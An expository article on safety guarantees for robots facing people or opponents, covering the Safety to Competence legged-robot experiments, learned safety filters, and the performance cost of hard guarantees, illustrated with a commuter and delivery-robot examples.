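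The theorem applies only to safe policies, so it does not rule out a robot gaining by switching to an unsafe one. Suppose two robots race to a line, and each wins half the time if both play safely. If one switches to an unsafe sprint, it falls and loses in 30% of races but wins the other 70%. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, its average score per race rises from 0 to 0.4.

The theorem also requires a safe starting state, which may not exist. If the constraint forbids all contact on a small field, an equally fast opponent may be able to corner the robot however the robot moves. A constraint against causing a collision is easier to guarantee, because the robot can avoid approaching the opponent by standing still.

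### The touchdown experiments

Wu and colleagues tested their method, *Safety to Competence* (S2C), on four-legged Unitree Go2 robots. In the symmetric game, two robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses. In the asymmetric game, one robot attacks and the other tries to hold it off until time runs out.

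S2C first trains a filter against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains both players' policies with the filter on, against current and earlier opponents, and keeps the same filter on after training. The four comparison methods train safety and skill together. One ends a training game at the first violation, one subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation, and two (CPO and PPO-Lagrangian) limit expected violations. Wu and colleagues also tested each of the four with S2C's filter added after training. The table gives the percentage of simulated games won, then the percentage without a safety violation.

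| Training method | Symmetric, no filter | Symmetric, filter added later | Asymmetric, no filter | Asymmetric, filter added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End game at violation | 56.0; 84.2 | 51.3; 87.6 | 68.1; 69.7 | 46.0; 69.1 |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8; 75.9 | 53.5; 89.2 | 51.4; 68.9 | 41.6; 76.6 |
| CPO | 37.6; 65.3 | 40.5; 84.3 | 22.3; 46.9 | 30.6; 71.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2; 69.1 | 44.6; 91.5 | 63.0; 67.6 | 49.5; 75.7 |

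S2C, which used the filter throughout, won 76.5% of symmetric games and had no violations in 90.0% of them. In the asymmetric game, it won 77.5% and had no violations in 87.9%. S2C's strongest opponent in the symmetric tournament had a net win rate of 0.11 against it, equivalent to 55 wins and 44 losses in 100 games. The strongest opponents of the other eight methods had net win rates of 0.54 to 0.75 against them.

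Some of these opponents had no filter, so S2C also held up against some recklessness. But the true exploitability could be well above 0.11, because the tournament included only policies from the nine methods. None of them had trained specifically to beat the finished S2C policy, as a determined opponent would.

In the hardware tests, one person played the asymmetric game against a real robot, with ten trials per role for each method. As attacker, the S2C robot reached the line in seven trials and avoided violations in eight. As defender, it stopped the person from reaching the line in seven trials and avoided violations in nine. The next best method, which ends training games at a violation, succeeded in five trials as attacker and six as defender, so the difference in success could easily be chance. The S2C robot had violations in three of its 20 trials, which is compatible with a true rate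 anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

The CPO robot committed no violations as defender, but it never stopped the person, because it only wandered across the field. The S2C robot feinted past the person when attacking and followed sudden changes of direction when defending. The person also ran fastest against the S2C robot, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that this robot faced the hardest test, but a person may also run faster because the opponent is better. The experiments measure how hard the robot is to beat and do not measure how random its movements are.

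### Why adding the filter later did not help

Adding the filter after training made the other methods safer in the symmetric game, by up to 22.4 percentage points, and changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. In the asymmetric game, the filter sometimes lowered win rates sharply. The method that ends training games when a violation occurs won 68.1% of games without the filter and 46.0% with it, and the filter made it no safer.

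Wu and colleagues explain that these policies had been trained without the filter, so they kept proposing unsafe actions and the filter kept interrupting them. The grid example suggests how adding a filter after training can also make a robot predictable. Suppose that at speed 2 with a gap of 6, a robot trained without a filter picks speed 2 or speed 3 with equal probability. Speed 3 is unsafe and the closest safe speed is 2, so an opponent always sees the robot choose speed 2, even though its policy still randomises. A robot trained with the filter can learn that proposing 2 or 3 has the same result, and mix speeds 1 and 2 instead.

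*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *action aliasing* for this merging of different unsafe actions into one safe action. It proves that a designer can treat the filter as part of the robot's surroundings or as part of its policy without changing the best achievable reward. In practice, aliasing can slow learning under both approaches, because the robot gets the same result from a slightly unsafe proposal as from a very unsafe one. A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the filter's correction.

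Experiments without an opponent support the explanation. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) taught a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight, with a maximum score of 250. A policy trained without a safety filter scored 222 without the filter and 200 with it. A policy trained with the filter and a penalty for corrections scored 214, and its commands changed less than half as abruptly. This second policy had come to depend on the filter, and its score dropped to 31 without it.

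On a real drone, training with the filter raised the score from 264 to 316 out of 375. But a policy trained without the filter and penalised for violating the constraint reached 312, so most of the improvement may come from accounting for the constraint during training rather than from the filter.

### Learned filters are not perfect filters

S2C's filter is a neural network, and it let through a violation in about one in ten simulated symmetric games. Under the paper's definition, these violations may include collisions that the opponent caused. Even so, S2C does not provide the deterministic safety guarantee that the theorem assumes. Wu and colleagues do not establish how much a filter's errors could add to a policy's exploitability.

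A learned filter's estimate of safety may differ from what its own evasive manoeuvre achieves, as Tabbara (2025) notes in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*. Testing can show how often this matters. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, tested the learned Deception Game filter in the simulation with a pedestrian who may turn out to be a Segway rider. Of 20,000 ten-second encounters that began in the learned safe set, 438 ended in failure. Hu calculates from this, with 99.999% confidence, that the filter keeps the car safe in at least 97.34% of such encounters.

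Most failures happened when the car had misjudged the person. Hu therefore trained a second program to recognise starting situations where this was likely, and excluded them. In the remaining situations, 107 of 20,000 encounters failed, which raises the certified figure to 99.21%. In the excluded situations, about 5% of those tested, the car has to hand over control or switch to a more cautious filter.

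Even 99.21% allows a failure in one encounter out of 127. Hu stresses that the figure holds only for one fixed opponent, trained to be hostile. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a filter that becomes stricter when its predictions turn out wrong. Its guarantee limits the average rate of actions that the learned model classifies as unsafe, so it does not count unsafe actions that the model misclassifies as safe. All these methods give a probabilistic assurance.

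A wheeled delivery robot is easier to make safe than a four-legged one on a playing field. It can brake and stand still without falling over, so its designer may be able to prove a simple but imperfect filter safe without a neural network.

### The pedestrian who always pushes ahead

In the daily crossing, yielding is the robot's only safe action, so a safety filter changes every "go" to "yield". This leaves the robot with nothing to randomise, and a pedestrian can exploit it every time.

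Wu and colleagues' theorem does not protect the robot from the pedestrian, because the crossing is not a zero-sum game and she is not following a safe policy in the theorem's sense. Stepping out is safe for her only because the robot yields. If she used only actions that were safe whatever the robot did, she would yield too, and each would lose half a second. She also faces no penalty for stepping in front of a robot that always stops, whereas a player in the touchdown game loses by running into the other player.

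The robot can still discourage a person from pushing ahead, because once it has stopped, it can safely stay in her way for a few seconds. Suppose that if she waits, the robot passes at a speed from which it could still stop, and she loses one second. If she pushes ahead, the robot blocks her with probability q and delays her by D seconds. Waiting is then better for her on average when qD is more than 1. With a three-second delay, the robot has to block her in just over a third of the encounters in which she pushes ahead. She would notice this within days, and the delays would not injure her.

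Randomising doesn't help here, because only the average delay matters to her. Blocking her for 1.2 seconds every time deters her as much as blocking her for 3.6 seconds one time in three, and she can learn the fixed rule faster. A random choice is more useful when somebody, like the child in front of the two passages, can stop the robot by guessing its next move.

Blocking also delays the robot. Suppose the robot loses one second each morning if it yields and four if it blocks. If the pedestrian stops pushing ahead after ten mornings, the robot has lost 30 extra seconds, which it recovers over the next 30 mornings because it no longer has to yield. If she never stops, it loses four seconds a day instead of one. If she is a stranger who will not come back, the delay is worthwhile only if other people hear about it or the whole fleet behaves the same way.

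The threat hardly works on a wide pavement. A pedestrian who sees the stationary robot two metres ahead and moves 0.6 metres aside to pass it walks about 18 centimetres further, which takes roughly an eighth of a second. Blocking works in narrow places such as gates and doorways, but it can also trap a wheelchair user there. On a road crossing, it could hold somebody in the path of traffic. Adding these cases to the safety constraint makes the robot safer but removes some of the places where it could use the threat.

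The robot can also influence people by where it stops. Camara and Fox note that a vehicle that keeps its distance encourages pedestrians to cross, so a robot that stops far back may encourage people to push ahead. Stopping closer would encourage them less, and the robot could still keep its safety guarantee if it approached slowly enough. Soni and Fox suggest that future models should penalise closeness and collisions separately.

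## How much performance does a hard guarantee cost?

The performance lost to a hard guarantee is the best average payoff a robot could earn without the safety constraint, minus the best it can earn while always satisfying it. This difference is never negative, because a robot without the constraint can use every strategy that a constrained robot can. A designer can easily overestimate the difference by comparing the unconstrained robot with a safe plan that is more cautious than the constraint requires.

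In the daily crossing, the effect of the guarantee on performance depends on how often the pedestrian goes. If the pedestrian goes in a fifth of encounters, always yielding is both safe and best on average, so the guarantee doesn't reduce performance. With the timid pedestrian, who goes once in a thousand encounters, the guarantee worsens average performance by about 0.4 seconds per encounter if a crash counts as 100 seconds.

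### A commuter with a deadline

Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013), in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, give the example of an employee who must get to work within 60 minutes, to be sure of making a meeting, and wants the shortest average journey. Setting off by car takes one minute, and *Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity* (2016) gives the drive as 20, 30 or 70 minutes, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Going by car therefore averages 33 minutes, the shortest of any option, but takes 71 minutes one morning in ten. The bicycle always takes 45 minutes, so the guarantee seems to add 12 minutes to the average journey.

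A better plan is for the employee to try the train, wait if it is delayed, and go home and cycle after three delays in a row. This journey never takes more than 58 minutes and averages about 37.45 minutes. Both figures match the times in the table.

| What happens | Probability | Journey |
|---|---|---|
| Train on time | 90% | 37 min |
| One delay | 9% | 41 min |
| Two delays | 0.9% | 45 min |
| Three delays, then the bicycle | 0.1% | 58 min |

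The guarantee therefore costs 4.45 minutes. The other 7.55 minutes of the apparent cost came from a needlessly cautious plan.

Nearly all of the 4.45 minutes comes from giving up the car. The bicycle adds almost nothing to the average, because the employee needs it only one morning in a thousand. Waiting for the train however long it took, instead of cycling, would save an average of about half a second a day.

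Performance does not fall smoothly as the limit gets tighter. The next table uses the same times: two minutes to reach the station, four for each delay and three to get home.

| Longest journey allowed | Best plan that keeps the limit | Average | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 min | Car | 33 min | 0 |
| 58 min | Train; home after three delays | 37.45 min | 4.45 min |
| 54 min | Train; home after two delays | 37.53 min | 4.53 min |
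| 50 min | Train; home after one delay | 38.3 min | 5.3 min |
| 45 min | Bicycle | 45 min | 12 min |
| Under 45 min | None | – | – |

Tightening the limit from 58 minutes to 50 costs less than a minute, but one minute more adds almost seven.

A weaker guarantee reduces average performance less. *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* (2025) compares guarantees that hold in every outcome with guarantees that hold with probability one or with some lower stated probability. If the employee needs to meet the 60-minute limit on only 90% of mornings, the car is sufficient and the guarantee adds no time. For 95%, the employee can toss a fair coin each morning to choose between the car and the train plan, which averages 35.2 minutes. For 99%, the employee can take the car with a probability of 10% each morning and otherwise follow the train plan,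 which averages 37.0 minutes. Each percentage point above 90% adds about 27 seconds a day on average.

A probabilistic target can also rule out the car. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) gives a version of the example with slightly shorter delays, in which an employee wants to arrive within 40 minutes on 95% of mornings. The train arrives within that time on 99% of mornings, but the car does so on only 90%.

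These averages matter to someone who makes the journey many times. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) restricts its robots to deterministic strategies because it is concerned with how a robot behaves in one deployment, not on average over many. A pedestrian who meets a robot once likewise cares about that encounter.

### Planning for the worst case and the usual case

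The general method behind the commuting example is *beyond-worst-case synthesis*. Brenguier, Clemente and colleagues (2015), in *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis*, call a fully hostile environment a "bold abstraction" of reality that can lead to overcautious plans. But a plan based on expected behaviour gives no guarantee if its statistics are unreliable.

Beyond-worst-case synthesis looks for one strategy that meets two thresholds:

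- every possible outcome costs less than μ, whatever the other player does
- the average cost is below ν if the other player follows a given probabilistic model.

The probabilities matter only for ν. Even if the model gives a human action a probability of zero, the strategy must keep the cost below μ if somebody takes that action.

A small game from one of Bruyère and colleagues' proofs can serve as a robot example. A delivery robot reaches a gate where a child sometimes blocks the way. Each attempt to pass takes two minutes and succeeds half the time, according to the model. A detour always takes six minutes, and the robot must arrive in less than 13. The algorithm has five steps:

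1. Make a copy of every state for each number of minutes the robot may have used, from 0 to 12, and one more for "too late". "At the gate after four minutes" and "at the gate after six minutes" are now different states.
2. Mark the copies in which the robot has arrived in time.
3. Work backwards from these to find every copy from which the robot can force an arrival in time, whatever the child does. If the starting state is not among them, no strategy can keep the limit.
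4. Delete all the other copies. Every strategy that remains keeps the limit.
5. Add the model's probabilities and find the strategy with the lowest average time, which a computer can do by linear programming. Compare the result with ν.

After six minutes at the gate, the robot can still take the detour and arrive after 12 minutes. If it tried the gate a fourth time and failed, it would arrive after 14 minutes, so the algorithm rules out that attempt. The best strategy is to try up to three times and then take the detour, which takes 4.25 minutes on average. A robot with no limit would keep trying and take 4 minutes on average, so the guarantee adds 15 seconds. Always taking the detour would add two minutes.

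The robot needs memory because the gate looks the same at every attempt. A rule that depends only on the current situation can make the robot try the gate every time, in which case a persistent child could block it for ever, or take the detour every time. Bruyère and colleagues note that randomising does not help, because a robot that always has some chance of trying again can exceed the limit.

If the model is wrong, the robot still stays within its limit but may lose time. Trying the gate is worthwhile only if more than a third of attempts succeed. If a child blocks every attempt, the robot takes 12 minutes, twice as long as the detour.

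Meeting both thresholds takes more computation than meeting either one alone. For problems like this one, a computer can find the best worst-case strategy or the best average strategy in polynomial time. The combined problem takes *pseudo-polynomial* time, meaning the work grows with the value of μ and not just with its number of digits. A model with 10,000 states and a ten-minute limit, counted in seconds, has about six million state copies, one per state for each second. Bruyère and colleagues prove that the combined problem is NP-hard, so a much faster general method is unlikely to exist. A strategy's memory can also grow in proportion to μ.

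A constraint such as "never move while touching a person" is simpler because it allows no violations, so the robot doesn't have to count them. The designer can compute the safe set and then maximise average reward within it. Oh and colleagues proved that enforcing the constraint with a perfect safety filter sacrifices no further performance.

When performance is averaged over an endless period, a hard guarantee can reduce it by almost nothing. *Expectations or Guarantees?* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2014) describes a strategy that aims for the best average for K steps and adds up the results. If the total is too low, it switches to the best worst-case strategy for L steps to make up the loss, then starts again. As K grows, the chance of having to make up a loss falls exponentially, while L needs to grow only polynomially. In the parts of the game where the robot can keep the worst-case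 limit, its average can therefore come as close as the designer likes to the best average possible without that limit. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that later work also solved the problem for strategies with unlimited memory. These results suit quantities like energy or punctuality, but not injuries.

### Putting a price on harm

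Instead of imposing a constraint, the expected-utility solution assigns harm a finite penalty K. Suppose a risky action gains g compared with the safe one and causes harm with probability q. It changes the average payoff by g − qK, so the robot takes it whenever q is below g/K. If g is half a second, the robot accepts any risk below 1 in 200 when K is 100 seconds, and any risk below 1 in 2 million when K is a million seconds.

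When the payoff includes this penalty, a guarantee that rules out the action lowers the payoff by g − qK, or by zero if that is negative. For the timid pedestrian, where q is one in a thousand, the loss is 0.4 seconds if K is 100 and zero if K is 500 or more. Two designers who agree on all the facts can therefore disagree about the loss if they value harm differently.

A large enough penalty can replace the constraint if the model is finite and fully known and a safe policy exists. Such a model has finitely many pure memoryless policies, so those that can cause harm do so with at least some probability δ > 0. If no policy can gain more than G over the best safe one, any penalty K above G/δ makes every harmful policy worse than that safe one. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) show in *Safe Value Functions* that a sufficient finite penalty always exists in their setting and that larger ones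 do not reduce performance, but that the smallest one is often impossible to compute.

The penalty also depends on how far ahead the danger lies. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works out how large it must be when each action has one certain result. Suppose rewards lie between r_min and r_max per step, and each step's delay multiplies their value by γ. An unsafe action leads to a violation within H steps, after which the robot loses C at every step for ever. Comparing the best unsafe course with the worst safe one shows that it is enough if

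C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 for a violation ten steps away and about 151 for one 500 steps away.

Around people, nobody knows δ, and it can change. If g is half a second and the penalty K is 1,000 seconds, g/K is one in 2,000. The robot then yields where pedestrians step out once in 1,000 encounters, but not on a street where more careful people step out once in 10,000.

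If people on the second street later become bolder, a robot that relies on its old estimate will keep going, and one that updates its estimate will start to yield only after enough people have stepped out in front of it. A hard constraint does not depend on such estimates.

### Robot arms that share a table with people

Much of the research on these trade-offs uses robot arms that stack or sort objects a person can also move during the task. The guarantees are mostly about finishing the task or staying within an energy budget, not preventing injury, but the designer still has to choose whether to optimise for the worst case or the average.

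Muvvala and colleagues use stochastic games that combine a person's deliberate choices with chance events such as a failed grasp. If the person gets one move for each of the robot's, they can undo everything it does, so no strategy guarantees that the robot will finish. Earlier planners avoided this by assuming a maximum number of interventions. Muvvala and colleagues object that if the maximum is 30, the robot will plan as if the interference ends after the thirtieth intervention, when the evidence that it will continue is stronger than ever. They instead assume a 5% chance at every state that the person stops intervening, and look for the strategy most likely to complete the task.

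Computing these strategies exactly soon becomes impractical as the number of locations grows. In the version with alternating moves, five objects and four locations give 148 states. With nine locations there are 2.3 million states, and finding a strategy took 678 seconds. With ten, the program that builds the model ran out of memory.

*Let's Collaborate* (Muvvala, Amorese and Lahijanian, 2022) uses *regret*, the extra energy the robot spends because it didn't know in advance what the person would do. In the paper's example, a robot can build an arch either close to a person, who may interfere, or out of the person's reach.

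| Where the robot builds | Energy if the person doesn't interfere | Energy if the person interferes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the person | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Out of reach | 5 | 5 | 4 |

A worst-case planner builds out of reach and always uses 5 units. A robot that minimises regret builds close to the person, which uses 7 units if the person interferes and 1 unit if they don't, a saving of 4. With a budget of 7, the robot can build close by and be certain to finish within budget, but with a budget of 6 it would have to build out of reach. Building close by uses fewer units on average if the person interferes less than two-thirds of the time, but the robot doesn't need to know this probability to minimise regret.

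The researchers tried the method on a real robot arm. In one run, the arm began building an arch near a person, who removed a support. The arm then built the arch out of the person's reach, using 6 of its budgeted 10 units in total. It would have used 4 if it had started there. In another run, the arm had to line up three blocks with a budget of 20. This would take 12 units out of reach, or 2 with a cooperative person. The person interfered at first, so the arm moved away, but it switched to cooperating when a later move by the person made that possible again.

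A larger budget leaves more room for cooperation but requires more computation. For the arch, raising the budget from 10 to 18 increased computing time from 405 to 898 seconds and memory use from 6 to 22 gigabytes. *Efficient Symbolic Approaches for Quantitative Reactive Synthesis with Finite Tasks* (2023) speeds up the calculation with a more compact representation of the game.

Sometimes no strategy can guarantee success, for instance because the person can always take the arch apart. For these cases, *Beyond Winning Strategies* (Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian, 2024) proposes that the robot use an *admissible* strategy. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy does at least as well against every human behaviour and better against some. Giving up is not admissible if trying could succeed.

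Admissible strategies can be too optimistic. In a grid example, a robot can reach its goal in 5 moves if the other player cooperates, but needs a budget of 12 to guarantee reaching it. An admissible strategy may risk the short route even when the robot could guarantee success another way. Muvvala and colleagues therefore define *admissible winning* strategies, which guarantee success wherever possible and still take advantage of cooperation.

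Muvvala and Lahijanian (2024), in *Admissibility Over Winning*, rank the robot's strategies. The robot guarantees success if it can. Otherwise, it looks for a strategy that might succeed and cannot make the task impossible. If no such strategy exists, it acts "hopefully", assuming that the person will not make the worst moves. In their example, the person can move a block out of the robot's reach, and the robot assumes that this won't happen before it grasps the block. After that, the robot can keep the task possible, but the person can still prevent it from finishing.

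A strategy that depends on the person's cooperation is reasonable when the worst result is an unfinished arch. If the worst result is an injury, the designer has to remove that option and let the robot stop instead. *Making Robot-Human Interactions Safer*, an article from the engineering society ASME, quotes one of the researchers as saying the work is "still in the lab". The demonstrations are individual runs, so they do not show how much energy a robot would save on average with many people.

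### When the guarantee is cheap

A guarantee reduces performance only slightly if the robot's fallback is nearly as good as its usual action or is rarely needed. The commuter's bicycle takes much longer than the train, but it barely raises the average journey time because the train is seldom delayed three times. For a delivery robot on a pavement, the fallback is to stop, which usually delays it by a few seconds.

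A robot also loses less performance to the guarantee if it can wait before committing. If the commuter had to choose one means of transport before leaving home and stick to it, only the bicycle would be certain to meet the limit. Good brakes let a robot decide later. The robot in the stopping example, which travels at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², has to react when a person is 1.57 metres away. If it could brake at only 0.5 m/s², it would have to react at 4.72 metres, and would slow down for many people who were never going to cross its path.

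Better information also reduces the time lost. The same robot has to slow to 0.59 m/s if somebody could step out of a doorway a metre ahead. If it travels two metres at this speed, it loses about 1.4 seconds per doorway. If a sensor showed it early enough that the doorway was empty, it would save that time. In the Deception Game simulation, planning for what the car might learn about the person was about 1.5 seconds faster than guarding against every type of person, but the guarantee then held only under the inference hypothesis.

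### When the guarantee is expensive

The cost can rise very quickly as crowds get denser. Suppose pedestrians pass at random moments and a robot needs a five-second gap to cross their path. If one pedestrian passes every ten seconds on average, the robot waits about 1.5 seconds. At one every two seconds it waits about 17 seconds, and at one every second it waits well over two minutes, about eight times as long.

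If a delivery robot has no safe place to stop, for example at a road crossing that pedestrians could block, it may never be able to set off without breaking its guarantee. The robot then loses the whole value of the delivery, unless the designer finds another route or the city builds a traffic island where it can wait.

A hard guarantee reduces performance more when people change their behaviour to exploit the robot. A designer who calculates the average from recordings of polite pedestrians will find that a yielding robot loses half a second per encounter in the daily crossing, but it loses a full second once everybody exploits it. With beyond-worst-case synthesis, such changes can push the average above ν, but the worst-case limit μ still holds.

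Pedestrians may learn to exploit the robot at the crossing, so its designer can calculate the average delay twice, once for people as they behave now and once for people who always push ahead. If the delay in the second case, a full second per encounter, is acceptable, the designer does not need to predict how many pedestrians will learn to do this.
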